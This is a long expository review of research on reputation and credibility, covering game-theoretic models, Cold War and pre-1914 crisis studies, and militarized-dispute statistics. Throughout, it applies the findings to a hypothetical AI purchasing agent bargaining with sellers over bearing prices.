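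The model includes both earlier results as extremes. It approaches Kreps and Wilson's result as the news becomes uninformative, and Selten's as the news becomes fully revealing. In the second case, each entrant behaves as if there were only one round to play, and the incumbent earns what it would earn from a single market.

Dilmé and Kolb don't discuss software, so applying their model to AI agents is an inference. But people can examine an AI agent in ways that they can't examine a chain store. An evaluator might publish tests of how the underlying model bargains, or the manufacturer might publish the agent's instructions. A seller might even obtain a copy of the agent and run it through the same negotiation a thousand times. If the copy always paid $100 when the alternative was $104, the seller would insist on $100 whatever the log showed. Whether the real agent walked away or backed down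 would then make no difference to its credibility.

Weaker evidence would matter less. When the alternative is $104, walking away is worthwhile if it leads on average to at least half of one later price cut before new information erodes the reputation. An occasional, noisy evaluation would probably leave the reputation intact long enough for that. If the other supplier charged $120, the reputation would have to last for two and a half price cuts. The evaluation would also have to test bargaining, because the models' cooperation in Affonso's games was a poor guide to what they demanded.

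Even with news, an incumbent that gives way in this model loses its whole reputation, because Dilmé and Kolb keep the assumption that a tough incumbent always fights. The retreat matters less only because the reputation was worth less to begin with. They suggest that further work study a tough incumbent that occasionally gives way.

### Reputations that fade

Even without outside news, a reputation can disappear if others see the actor's conduct imperfectly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that under these conditions an ordinary player can't keep up a pretence forever, because the other players almost surely learn that it is an ordinary player.

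The process starts when the pretence succeeds. Suppose sellers see only a rough monthly average of what the purchasing agent paid, and after several years they are nearly certain the agent is firm. One slightly high average hardly changes their minds, because even a firm agent would have one now and then. The agent can therefore give way occasionally with almost no harm to its reputation. But the lapses add up, and eventually the averages are too high to be a firm agent's.

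If sellers saw every move exactly, a single lapse would expose the agent, so it might never lapse. Cripps and colleagues note that permanent reputations are possible under perfect monitoring. A detailed log therefore makes each retreat more damaging but can also make a reputation last longer. Their result concerns the long run, and a patient player may still benefit from its reputation for years before it fades.

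They suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs fresh uncertainty about types, such as a chance that the player's type changes. That chance would also help an agent recover from a retreat. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the manufacturer secretly replaces its agent, and that the replacement is equally likely to be firm or soft. If a concession had lowered the sellers' belief that the agent is firm to 0.14, and they learned nothing more, that belief would rise to 0.16 after a month and 0.31 after a year. A reputation for firmness would decline towards 0.5 in the same way, so an expensive walkout would also be worth less over time.

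### Short and erasable records

Cripps and colleagues assume that observers remember everything they have seen. In Liu's *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2011), customers have to pay to look into a firm's past, so they don't look back very far. An opportunistic firm behaves well until even the customers who look back furthest would find nothing wrong. It then exploits the customers who trust it most and starts building its reputation again. An earlier version of the paper, Liu (2006), finds this cycle in every equilibrium for a wide class of games.

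If sellers read only an agent's last three negotiations, a retreat would hurt it only for the next three. Software can easily read long logs, so sellers that use AI agents might look back much further than Liu's customers do, though they would still depend on the log being complete.

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models firms that can delete entries from their own records. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never deletes anything. An opportunistic firm chooses its quality each time and can delete the result, which costs it less than supplying high quality. Customers see the remaining entries, but not how many are missing or how old the firm is.

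An opportunistic firm that cheats and deletes the evidence has a clean record, but a shorter one than an honest firm of the same age. Customers can therefore judge a firm's honesty only by its record's length, and they distrust firms with short records. An opportunistic firm won't pay for high quality unless its reputation improves quickly, because it can cheaply keep the reputation it has by cheating and deleting the evidence. But reputations improve slowly when customers expect honest firms to have long records. Pei proves that if firms last long enough, an opportunistic firm's expected payoff falls to about what it would earn with no reputation, even if only a small fraction of firms are opportunistic.

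Pei cites suggestive evidence that sellers get rid of bad reviews. One study found that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, although many buyers were dissatisfied. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, reaches a similarly pessimistic result for strangers who meet at random and choose whether to disclose evidence of their past conduct.

The manufacturer would have the same temptation if it kept its own agent's log. Carrying out the threat to leave would have cost it $4,000, while deleting the record of the negotiation in which the agent backed down might cost almost nothing. The manufacturer could also give the agent a new identifier and an empty log. Sellers who knew this would learn little from a log with three walkouts and no retreats. For those walkouts to be worth their cost, someone other than the manufacturer would have to keep the log, number every negotiation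 so that gaps were visible, and record when the agent began trading.

### When both sides pretend to be stubborn

Most of these models allow only one side to build a reputation, but *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) allows both to. Two players have to divide a sum of money, and each may be obstinate, meaning it demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary player imitates an obstinate one, because once it shows that it would accept less, it ends up conceding to the other's demand. Both players therefore hold out, as in Kreps and Wilson's two-sided game.

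In the bearings example, the seller's cost is $84 and the agent's alternative is $104, which leaves $20 per bearing to divide. The agent demands $12 of this by insisting on a price of $92, and the seller demands $16 by insisting on $100. Suppose that each day of delay costs either side 10% of its eventual gain, and that each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is obstinate.

In equilibrium, each side gives in just often enough that the other does equally well by waiting or giving in. The seller would get $8 by giving in now. Waiting a day costs it $0.80, but it gains an extra $8 if the agent gives in, so the agent must give in at a rate of 10% a day. The agent would get only $4 by giving in, so waiting costs it $0.40 a day. It also gains an extra $8 if the other side gives in, so the seller must give in at a rate of 5% a day.

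As the days pass, each side looks more obstinate to the other. At these rates, the seller would be sure after 23 days that the agent was obstinate, but the agent would need 46 days to be sure about the seller. This can't be an equilibrium, because an ordinary seller would see on day 23 that waiting was pointless and give in, and an ordinary agent that expected this would have held out a little longer. Abreu and Gul show that both sides must become certain of the other's obstinacy at the same moment. For this to happen here, the seller has to give in at the start with a probability of about 68%.

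The seller is in the weaker position because its larger demand leaves the agent so little that the agent loses little by waiting. Still, the two may wait for up to 23 days, and if both are in fact ordinary, the delay destroys on average about 8% of the money they are dividing, or about $1,600 on 1,000 bearings.

Being able to look stubborn doesn't help either player when they are evenly matched. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, Levin (2006) points out that if the two sides are identical, neither gives in at the start, and each expects to earn only what it would have got by accepting the other's demand immediately. If both demand 60%, for example, each expects 40%, which is less than an even split would have given them.

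The delay shrinks as obstinate players become rarer. If each side saw only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other was obstinate, the seller in the example would give in immediately with a probability of about 97%. As that chance approaches zero, the delay disappears, and the more patient player gets the larger share if both can choose from a wide enough range of demands. An agent that lost 5% a day, facing a seller that lost 10%, would get two thirds of the money. Abreu and Gul also show that, once the demands are made, the order and timing of offers don't affect the result as long as both sides can make offers often, which software can easily do.

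Abreu and Gul model a single dispute, but with a public log, the next seller could see how it ended. If obstinate buyers never give in, a seller who read that the agent had once given in would know it wasn't obstinate, and the agent would have to accept the seller's demand at once.

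## What leaders said in crises

All of these models assume that observers who learn of a retreat take it into account. Three political scientists doubted that governments do this, and studied how leaders in past crises judged opponents who had backed down before. If retreats damage credibility, people on the other side should bring them up when deciding whether to believe the next threat. None of the three found much evidence that people did this, though their explanations differed.

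### Soviet lessons from American defeats

The United States fought in several Third World conflicts more to deter the Soviet Union than to protect anything it valued there. In *Peripheral visions*, Hopf (1994) argued that fighting for this reason was unnecessary. He asked what Soviet leaders inferred from American successes and failures between 1965 and 1990.

Hopf divided the conflicts into Soviet gains (Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua) and Soviet losses (Ghana in 1966, the Middle East from 1967 to 1980, and Grenada in 1983). He considered Vietnam a crucial case because the United States lost there after its officials had insisted for years that its credibility was at stake. If Soviet leaders didn't take even that defeat as a sign of general weakness, they were unlikely to read much into smaller ones. Hopf found that deterrence theory failed this test, and failed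 again in Iran and Nicaragua, where he thought it should have passed easily. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's summary in *Revisiting Reputation*, Soviet leaders drew no conclusions from American conduct in such places about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

Hopf's finding covers only inferences between distant cases, such as from Angola to Berlin. A Soviet leader could have ignored Angola when thinking about Berlin and still have expected less American resistance in the next African civil war. The finding therefore counts against the claim officials used to justify Vietnam, that backing down in one place damages credibility everywhere, but a seller of bearings might still learn from how the purchasing agent treated another seller of bearings.

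### Mercer's theory of attribution

Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and international politics*, thought that people judge an opponent's character, but their own wishes bias the judgment. He compared how well deterrence theory and a theory from social psychology explained a series of crises before the First World War, including the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06 and the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09.

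Psychologists call the way people explain behaviour "attribution". An observer can attribute a retreat to the actor's character or to its circumstances, but only an explanation based on character helps predict what the actor will do when circumstances change. According to Mercer, a reputation exists only once an observer has explained an act by the actor's character and used that character to predict later behaviour.

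His main claim, the desires hypothesis, is that people explain an act differently depending on whether they wanted it to happen. They attribute unwelcome acts to the other party's character and welcome ones to circumstances, which can include their own efforts. A government that wanted its opponent to retreat can therefore credit its own pressure.

| What the observer sees | Did the observer want it? | Explanation | Reputation that can form |
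|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary backs down | Yes | Circumstances | None |
| An adversary stands firm | No | Character | For resolve |
| An ally stands firm | Yes | Circumstances | None |
| An ally backs down | No | Character | For irresolution |

The Bosnian crisis can illustrate Mercer's theory. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina in 1908 over the protests of Serbia and its protector, Russia. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation, and Russia, whose army had not recovered from its defeat by Japan, gave way. German leaders wanted Russia to give way, so under Mercer's theory they would attribute its decision to the state of the Russian army or to their own firmness, and would not expect Russia to yield again once its army was stronger. Serbian leaders wanted Russia to hold out, so they would be the ones likely to conclude that Russia was weak.

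According to the theory, if a country fights for an ally, the ally will assume that the country had something to gain, such as trade, and will give it no credit for resolve. If the country doesn't fight, the ally may decide that it is weak by nature. In *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Maeda Yuji notes that a country that protects others can therefore get stuck with a reputation for weak resolve but can never earn one for strong resolve.

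He also reports an objection by the political scientist Dale Copeland. Mercer assumes that an ally sees its protector as an outsider, but long-standing allies may see each other as one team. People tend to attribute their own side's good behaviour to good character, so such an ally might well credit its protector for standing firm.

Mercer concludes that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for, but his theory gives Schelling more support than that where adversaries are concerned. If adversaries attribute firmness to character, a state could earn a reputation for resolve with them by making sacrifices to stand firm, even though backing down would not damage its reputation. Mercer's answer is partly that states can't control the lessons others learn, because observers form their own views of a state's reputation. Mitton replies in *Selling Schelling Short* that this undermines the theory,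 because if observers decide for themselves, there is no reason adversaries should always explain a retreat in the same way.

Mercer also studied the Korean War. Appel (2013), in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, quotes his conclusion that leaders did worry about their reputations but that "their worries were often mistaken." When North Korea attacked the South in 1950, the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, was certain that American credibility was at stake. Mercer, quoted in The American Conservative's *The Cult of “Credibility”*, writes that the French were worried too, but about American resolve, because it might lead to a major war over territory of little strategic value. This is good evidence that Acheson misjudged the French. But the United States did fight, so we can't tell from this episode what the French would have thought if it had stayed out.

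In the bearings example, the seller that got its $100 wanted the agent to give in, so it would attribute the concession to the agent's lack of alternatives. Another manufacturer buying jointly through the same agent had hoped to pay $92, so it would blame the agent. The theory gives less guidance about sellers who only read the log a month later, since they neither gained nor lost from the concession.

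### Press's test of past actions

Under Press's current calculus theory, leaders believe a threat if the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. They treat each crisis as if it were the first. This explanation requires no psychological bias. Press tested it against past actions theory, in which leaders judge a threat by the opponent's history of keeping or breaking commitments. His 2005 book covers German judgments of Britain and France in 1938–39, American and British judgments of the Soviet Union over Berlin in 1958–61, and American judgments of the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

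He examined the reasons leaders gave for believing or doubting a threat, and whether the opponent's credibility rose or fell over time.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. The timing can't show whether the military balance or past concessions changed their minds, because Britain and France were making concessions in the same years that Germany was rearming. The case therefore depends on the reasons German leaders gave. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that their enemies were worms, and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had let him take part of Czechoslovakia. This looks like an exception to Press's finding, as Mitton describes it, that leaders never referred to an opponent's past conduct when they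 assessed its threats. However, a boast to an audience is weak evidence of how Hitler reached his opinion.

Berlin is a better test because the two theories predict opposite results. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed turning West Berlin into a "free city", largely under East German control. If the Western powers did not reach an adequate agreement within six months, the Soviet Union would give East Germany control of access to the city. George and Smoke (1974) observe that his note had all the elements of a classical ultimatum: a demand, a time limit and a threat. The six months passed and Khrushchev did not carry out the threat.

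*What causes credibility?*, Press's 2001 doctoral thesis, examines how American and British officials judged Soviet threats between 1958 and 1962, when the Soviets repeatedly made threats and then backed down. If past actions determined credibility, the officials should have taken each new threat less seriously. If power and interests determined it, they should have taken the threats more seriously as the Soviet position improved. Press concluded from British and American archives that Soviet credibility grew. He also found that officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, yet did not use the Soviet record to assess Soviet threats.

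This is the sceptics' best evidence, but it doesn't prove that the record had no effect. Soviet credibility might have risen further if Khrushchev had carried out his threats. His retreat over the first deadline was also less clear than it looks. George and Smoke point out that another part of the note seemed to imply that the six-month deadline might apply only to starting negotiations, and Khrushchev privately gave the same interpretation two days later. An official who accepted this would not have thought that Khrushchev had backed down.

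Press concluded that countries should not fight to build a reputation, because others will believe a threat that serves substantial interests and has enough power behind it. His university, Dartmouth, quotes a passage in which he qualifies the claim about credibility with "at least during crises".

A seller who judged the purchasing agent this way would ignore last month's log and check what the other supplier charges today. If that price had fallen from $104 to $93, the seller would believe the agent's threat to leave rather than pay $100, even though the agent had made the same threat a month earlier and then stayed.

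### What crisis papers leave out

*Fighting for Credibility* (Harvey and Mitton, 2016) extends Mitton's defence of Schelling to deterrence theorists in general. Mercer tested the claim that a state's behaviour in the last crisis should govern what others expect of it, but Harvey and Mitton say that no serious scholar holds it. Some officials came close, though. Press quotes Dean Rusk, a later Secretary of State, who thought that if American commitments became unreliable, the communist world would draw conclusions leading to ruin and almost certainly to a catastrophic war. Refuting that belief was worth doing, but it leaves open the milder view that a state's record is one of several influences on what others expect.

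A more damaging objection is that when leaders cite an adversary's interests, their view of those interests may already reflect its past conduct. *Revisiting Reputation* points out that in the formal models, a retreat works by changing what observers believe about the actor's interests. Once their beliefs have changed, observers don't need to mention the retreat again. A seller might note that "this buyer can't afford to walk away" long after forgetting the negotiation where it learned this. A researcher who searched the seller's papers for references to the past would find none, and would count the note as evidence for current calculus.

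Saddam Hussein may have based his opinion of the United States on its past behavior. In 2003 he doubted that Americans would accept the casualties needed to overthrow him. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, trace this doubt back two decades, although it sounds like a judgment about present American interests. Saddam had remarked that the United States left Lebanon "immediately when some marines were killed", and they argue that the American decisions not to push on to Baghdad in 1991 and to leave Somalia in 1993 reinforced his view.

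Press briefly acknowledged that if leaders used an opponent's record to estimate its interests, this would be evidence that reputations matter. But he mostly looked for direct references to past behaviour, so he could have missed leaders who used the record without mentioning it. This weakens his evidence about the reasons officials gave more than his evidence about how credible they found Soviet threats over time. If officials had lowered their estimate of Soviet resolve every time Khrushchev let a threat lapse, they should have found his later threats less credible, whether or not they mentioned the earlier ones. They did not, so either the effect was small or the growth of Soviet power hid it.

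Crises may also be the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation. The political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders in a crisis concentrate on new information, such as troop movements and what the other side says in negotiations. They knew the opponent's record before the crisis began, so it should have had most of its influence on whether to start one. Discouraging challenges before any crisis begins is called general deterrence. When a reputation for resolve does this successfully, there are no crisis papers to read.

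Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982 fits both objections. The Argentine government based its view of British interests on Britain's record. It concluded from the retreats Costa Méndez had in mind that Britain did not care enough about such possessions to fight for them. Argentine leaders discussed that record only before the invasion. Afterwards, their representatives repeatedly said that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but did not cite past retreats as the reason. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, a study of only the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British task force would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered.

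Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add that Argentine leaders were reluctant to invade, and might never have done so if Britain had been firmer in earlier disputes. That is plausible but hard to test. Britain had also announced in 1981 that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its patrol ship in the area, and Press could cite this as a sign that Britain had little interest in the islands at the time. The Argentines learned only after invading that the British did not see the Falklands as a colony to negotiate over like the others. One case can't show how often a record of backing down invites a challenge, but dispute statistics suggest that states that back down face more challenges.

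Casler (2021) analysed the text of two collections of American national security documents, along with two case studies from the early Cold War, and found that diplomats discuss credibility as a matter of reputation while military officers discuss it as a matter of capability. A historian whose surviving sources are mainly military papers might therefore find more support for current calculus than one working mainly from diplomatic cables.

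The sceptics also need to explain why so many leaders worry about their reputation if it doesn't matter. Shiping Tang, another sceptic, called the worry a "cult". But not all leaders share it. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, President Jimmy Carter repeatedly resisted his national security adviser's calls to fight for reputation, while President Bill Clinton often invoked it during crises. They attribute such differences to leaders' own beliefs and psychology, which at least suggests that how much leaders worry about their reputation is a poor measure of how much danger it is in.

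### Opponents who remembered

Harvey and Mitton doubt that crises from before 1914 or between nuclear superpowers can show how a smaller country judges the United States. In more recent conflicts, they found opponents who did seem to judge it by its record. In late 1998 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević that he faced massive bombing over Kosovo. Milošević replied that he was sure "the bombing will be very polite." NATO had by then issued threats and ultimatums and let the deadlines pass, and its air campaign in Bosnia three years earlier had been limited. Milošević too was mistaken, since NATO kept bombing until he gave in.

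The evidence from Bosnia itself is less direct. In early September 1995, after the first wave of that air campaign, the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić accepted two of NATO's three demands but refused to move his heavy weapons away from Sarajevo. NATO resumed the bombing on September 5, and by September 21 the Serbs had removed about 250 of the weapons. Harvey and Mitton argue that Mladić held out because the UN and NATO had so often backed down or stopped bombing early. That explanation fits what he did, but they infer his reasons from his actions, and a commander who had never seen the UN or NATO back down might also have waited to see whether the bombing would continue.

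Milošević and Saddam Hussein don't fit Mercer's desires hypothesis well. As adversaries, both wanted the United States to back down, so under the hypothesis they should have attributed its retreats to circumstances. Instead, both seem to have concluded that Americans were unwilling to bear casualties.

In *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation*, Shannon and Dennis (2007) generalise this challenge to Mercer. They studied how militant Islamists perceived American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s onwards, and proposed that strong motives bias attributions in a different way from the one Mercer describes. People who are committed to believing that their enemy is weak can treat a retreat as proof, even though they welcomed it, and can explain away any firmness. Backing down then damages credibility, and standing firm does not repair it. Shannon and Dennis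 therefore agree with Mercer that wars for reputation are futile, but reject his reason for thinking that retreats are harmless.

Even the Cold War evidence depends on which side one studies. Press examined how Western officials judged the Soviet Union, while Danielle Lupton examined Presidents Dwight Eisenhower's and John F. Kennedy's relationships with Khrushchev. According to NIDS, she concluded that leaders can gain or lose a personal reputation for resolve through their words and actions. In H-Diplo's *RJISSF Roundtable 14-12* (2023), reviewers praised her archival evidence, and one took it to show that leaders and states have independent reputations, which would mean that a new president doesn't simply inherit the last one's.

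### Which explanations need a human observer

The desires hypothesis depends more on human psychology than any of the other mechanisms. A seller's program that applied Bayes' rule to the purchasing agent's log would draw the same conclusion from a concession whether or not the seller had profited from it. The bias that Shannon and Dennis describe also requires an observer that wants to believe something. Language models might reproduce either bias because they are trained on human writing. Researchers can check this by having models judge opponents in simulations.

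Remembering a conclusion but forgetting its source is also partly a human habit. Software can reread the full log before every negotiation. A researcher could also test the effect of one retreat by deleting it from the log and seeing whether the program's estimate changed, which would be impossible with the Argentine foreign ministry.

Current calculus, by contrast, can be a sensible way for any observer to judge a threat. If a seller knows exactly what the other supplier charges and how soon the manufacturer needs its bearings, the agent's past behaviour adds little. A seller that knows less about the present has to rely more on the log. Fearon's point about timing also applies to any observer, since all of them should revise their estimates when better information arrives during a dispute.

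*International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016) offers another reason for ignoring records, and it involves no bias. When a state's willingness to fight is very likely to change or differ between disputes, its conduct in one has no effect on later challengers. If there is a 5% chance that the manufacturer has replaced its agent, a month-old concession still counts heavily against the agent. If the chance is 80%, the probability a seller assigns to the agent being firm would recover from 0.14 to about 0.43 by the next order, and the concession would hardly matter.

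Sartori also found that some chance of a change in resolve gives states a reason to build a reputation, because a state that expects to be less resolved later can build one while it is still resolved. A manufacturer that expects to run short of bearings in the spring might therefore have its agent walk away from a bad price in the autumn, while it still has enough in stock.

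## What dispute statistics show

Researchers can use dispute statistics to look for effects on general deterrence that crisis papers miss. If backing down damages credibility, states that back down should face more challenges over the next few years than states that don't, whatever their rivals wrote about them. The most thorough test of this prediction found a large effect. Earlier studies gave mixed results, partly because they looked only at crises that had already begun.

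### Crises already under way

*Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth 1988) examined 58 cases in which one state (the challenger) threatened another, and a third state (the defender) tried to protect the target with a threat of its own. The defender's threat was more likely to fail if the defender had previously given in to the same challenger, but also if it had bullied that challenger into retreating. Huth had predicted the second result, reasoning that a challenger that has retreated once will be determined not to do so again. How the defender had treated other states made no detectable difference. By this account, a purchasing agent that forced a seller down to $92 might find that seller, but not others, harder to bargain down next month.

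Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, found a flaw in Huth's comparison. Huth had grouped cases by whether the defender, in its last crisis with the challenger, gave in, bullied, or bargained firmly but flexibly and reached a stalemate. He compared each group with the 18 cases in which the two states had never had a crisis before. Defenders' threats failed in only 11% of those 18 cases, against 45% of the 40 cases with a previous crisis, so any kind of previous crisis looked harmful. When Fearon compared the three groups with one another, he found differences that chance alone would produce about one time in three.

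Fearon's explanation for the 45% is that a defender that resisted last time, even if it eventually gave in, showed that it cared about the issue. A challenger that knows this and still comes back is probably determined, so a threat is less likely to stop it. Fearon later argued in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) that, for this reason, the most credible threats made during crises may fail more often than weaker ones. Suppose the purchasing agent were famous for walking out. Most sellers would open at $92, and the few that still insisted on $100 would tend to be those with another buyer waiting. A researcher who studied only the negotiations where a seller insisted on $100 would conclude that the agent's reputation was useless.

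Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalysed Huth's 58 cases with a statistical model in which the attacker anticipates whether the defender will fight. Of the three kinds of past crisis, only a stalemate had a clear enough effect to stay in the final model, where it made the defender more likely to fight. Having given in before had no clear effect. But the model estimates 21 coefficients from 58 cases, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

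*Revisiting Reputation* summarises two other results that are also hard to reconcile. Joseph Grieco found in 2001 that states faced more challenges from the same opponent if they had failed to use force in past crises, as the reputation argument predicts, but fewer if they had been defeated in past crises. Vesna Danilovic found in 2002 that a defender's interests were a better predictor than its reputation of whether it would succeed in protecting another state.

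### Counting new challenges

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo asked instead whether a dispute began at all. They used the Militarized Interstate Dispute dataset, which lists 2,332 incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether the first state started a dispute with the second. It matters who started it because a state that has backed down may pick a fight to repair its reputation, as Clare and Danilovic found among long-standing rivals. Such a fight would show that the state was worried about its reputation, but not that anyone thought less of it.

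Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also needed outcomes that observers would probably interpret the same way. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 militarily but gained politically, partly because attacking a stronger enemy had shown resolve. Stalemates and compromises are ambiguous too. They therefore gave a state a bad record only if it yielded without using force, and a good record only if it used force and achieved its full aims. The score for either event is 1 in the following year and falls by 0.1 each year after that until it reaches zero.

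An alternative score adjusts for how many disputes a state has been in. It subtracts the state's victories over the past ten years from its retreats and divides by the total number of disputes, giving recent ones more weight. Suppose a state yielded last year, compromised three years ago and won a war five years ago. The weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so the score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.19. The scale runs from −1 (all victories) to 1 (all retreats). A seller could apply the same formula to an agent's log.

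The analysis controls for the two states' relative and combined power, how democratic they are, whether they are neighbours or allies, and whether either is a major power. The most important control is the number of disputes the potential target was in over the previous ten years. A state in many disputes has more chances to yield and probably more enemies, so it could face more challenges even if nobody cared that it had yielded.

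Without this last control, a state that had yielded the previous year was more than two and a half times as likely to be challenged as one that hadn't yielded in ten years. With the control, it was still more than twice as likely. The alternative score gave similar results, as did a separate dataset of international crises. The effect also appeared when each pair of states was compared only with itself in different years, which rules out permanent differences, such as a dangerous location, as the explanation. The effect was smaller than those of many measures of power, but slightly larger than the effect of democracy, measured by comparing two full democracies with a pair that includes a full autocracy.

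The risk that one particular state will challenge another in a given year is small, and would still be small if it doubled. The dataset averages about 13 disputes a year worldwide, while 190 states can form almost 36,000 pairs of challenger and target. But each state has many potential challengers, so an increase in the risk from each of them adds up. An AI agent that buys from hundreds of sellers is similarly exposed to many potential challengers.

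Winning seemed to deter later challenges. A state with no victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had fought and won the year before. This result is more fragile than the one for yielding, because it disappears without the control for past disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expected this, since states that win wars also tend to be in many disputes, which would hide any benefit of winning. Still, the finding depends on that adjustment being right. Todd Sechser, a political scientist quoted by the University of Virginia, found that carrying out threats brought few reputational benefits and "considerable reputation costs". He studied states that make threats, so a state that wins after being challenged might fare better.

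### How far the damage spreads

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then excluded the challenger to which the state had yielded, leaving only states that had watched from outside. These observers were about 60% more likely to challenge a state that had yielded the previous year; with the earlier opponent included, the increase was over 100%. In the dispute data, these observers are the closest equivalent to a seller that reads about someone else's negotiation.

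The issue over which a state had yielded mattered even more. A state that had yielded over territory the previous year was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that hadn't done so in ten years. Yielding over something else had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and chance could explain it (p = 0.067). Disputes over who should govern a country followed much the same pattern, but disputes over policy did not, perhaps because that category covers such different quarrels.

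The fifteenfold figure probably overestimates how much yielding damages a state's reputation. States that yield over territory hold land that others already want. A government that gives up one valley may face a claim to the next because the border was always in dispute, even if nobody has revised their opinion of its resolve.

There was no statistically significant difference in the effect of a retreat between cases where the leader who had yielded was still in power and cases where that leader had left. For the purchasing agent, the closest equivalent to a change of leader would be a new language model under the old identifier. But a state keeps its army, borders and most of its interests when its leader changes, so this result is a poor guide to how sellers would treat the old model's log.

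Lupton (2018), in *Reexamining Reputation for Resolve*, found that leaders who responded more violently or severely to a crisis went longer before the same foreign leader challenged them again. The effect for states was less consistent, and her conclusions changed with how she measured resolve. Her findings are compatible with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's because she measured the benefit of firmness against one opponent, while they measured whether the harm from yielding outlasted the leader who yielded.

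Harvey and Mitton use case studies to argue that reputations sometimes transfer between similar crises. In their account, what the United States did in Bosnia shaped expectations in Kosovo, Kosovo shaped expectations in Iraq in 2003, and Iraq helped make American threats believable in Syria in 2013. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, agreed that year to give up his chemical weapons when Obama threatened air strikes, although the administration had let 11 earlier chemical attacks pass. In a review of their book, Gregory Miller agrees that reputations can transfer but finds the evidence thin. Each case study is under 15 pages long and relies on assumptions about what leaders were thinking, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after the supposed success. The 60% increase among observers is better evidence that reputations transfer, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a single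 crisis.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The same underlying cause might lead a state both to yield and to face more challenges later. Suppose the manufacturer is running out of cash and everyone in the trade knows it. Its agent accepts $100 this month, and next month other sellers ask for $103. The log would show a retreat followed by harder demands, even if no seller had read it.

The controls only partly address this explanation. The power index combines demographic, economic and military factors, but it would miss a divided government or a protector that had lost interest. Comparing a pair of states with itself over time controls for permanent weaknesses but not temporary ones. The territorial results count somewhat against the explanation, because a generally weak state should attract territorial challenges whatever it had yielded over. But a state that was weak along one border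 would produce the pattern that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found. The result for leaders doesn't separate weakness from reputation either, since both can outlast a leader.

In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected that the study measures how past disputes ended, not what challengers believed. She argued that calling the effect reputation assumes that states everywhere draw the same conclusion from a dispute and apply it years later. In her view, the results show only that states that are good at winning disputes end up in fewer of them. Her explanation fits the study's measure of victory better than its measure of yielding, which covers states that gave in without a fight. But she is right that the dataset does not record beliefs. The strongest reason to think beliefs are involved is that the effect is larger when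 the issue and the opponent are the same, which is only indirect evidence.

Pfundstein Chamberlain's research found that from 1945 to 2007 the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to force another state to change its behaviour, yet after the Cold War most of these threats failed to make the target give in. This is good evidence that a perfect record isn't enough to make threats work. It can't show how much harm a retreat would have done, because there were no retreats to study. Pfundstein Chamberlain thinks weak states believed that the United States would attack but doubted that it would accept heavy losses. Similarly, a seller might be certain that an AI agent would walk out of a negotiation but also that it would return within a week.

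The dataset has errors. Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years checking it for *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, over 10% of the total, and making major changes to another 234. When they reran other researchers' work on the corrected data, results about how disputes escalate, how long they last and whether the target responds changed substantially, and some reversed. According to PoliSciData's *Most MID Changes Hold*, a later review attributed many of these reversals to choices in the reruns, not to the corrections. Gibler and colleagues concluded that the errors should not affect what is known about why disputes begin, the question Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied.

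One bias works in the other direction. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, point out that states' strategic behavior tends to hide reputational damage from anyone who studies past disputes. A state that expects a retreat to ruin its credibility will try not to retreat, so the retreats in the data are disproportionately those that the state expected to do little damage. The retreats that states avoided might have done more damage than the typical retreat in the data.

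### Fighting for a reputation

Concern about reputation seems to cause wars, whether or not reputations work as leaders think. Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, reports that Ned Lebow classified 73 of 94 wars as motivated mainly by standing or revenge rather than security or material interest. But standing and revenge cover more than a reputation for resolve, and the count depends on one scholar's judgment of motives. Dafoe therefore looked for leaders who should care more about their reputation for reasons largely unrelated to the dispute.

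With Devin Caughey, he compared American presidents from the South, where a "culture of honor" puts more weight on a person's reputation for resolve, with presidents from elsewhere. He also compared leaders early in their time in office with the same leaders later on, because a new leader has less of a record and more years to benefit from one. In both comparisons, conflict behaviour differed in the ways his model predicted, and he concluded that concern for reputation was an extremely important cause of war. The comparison by time in office is more convincing, since Southern presidents may differ from others in more than their sense of honour.

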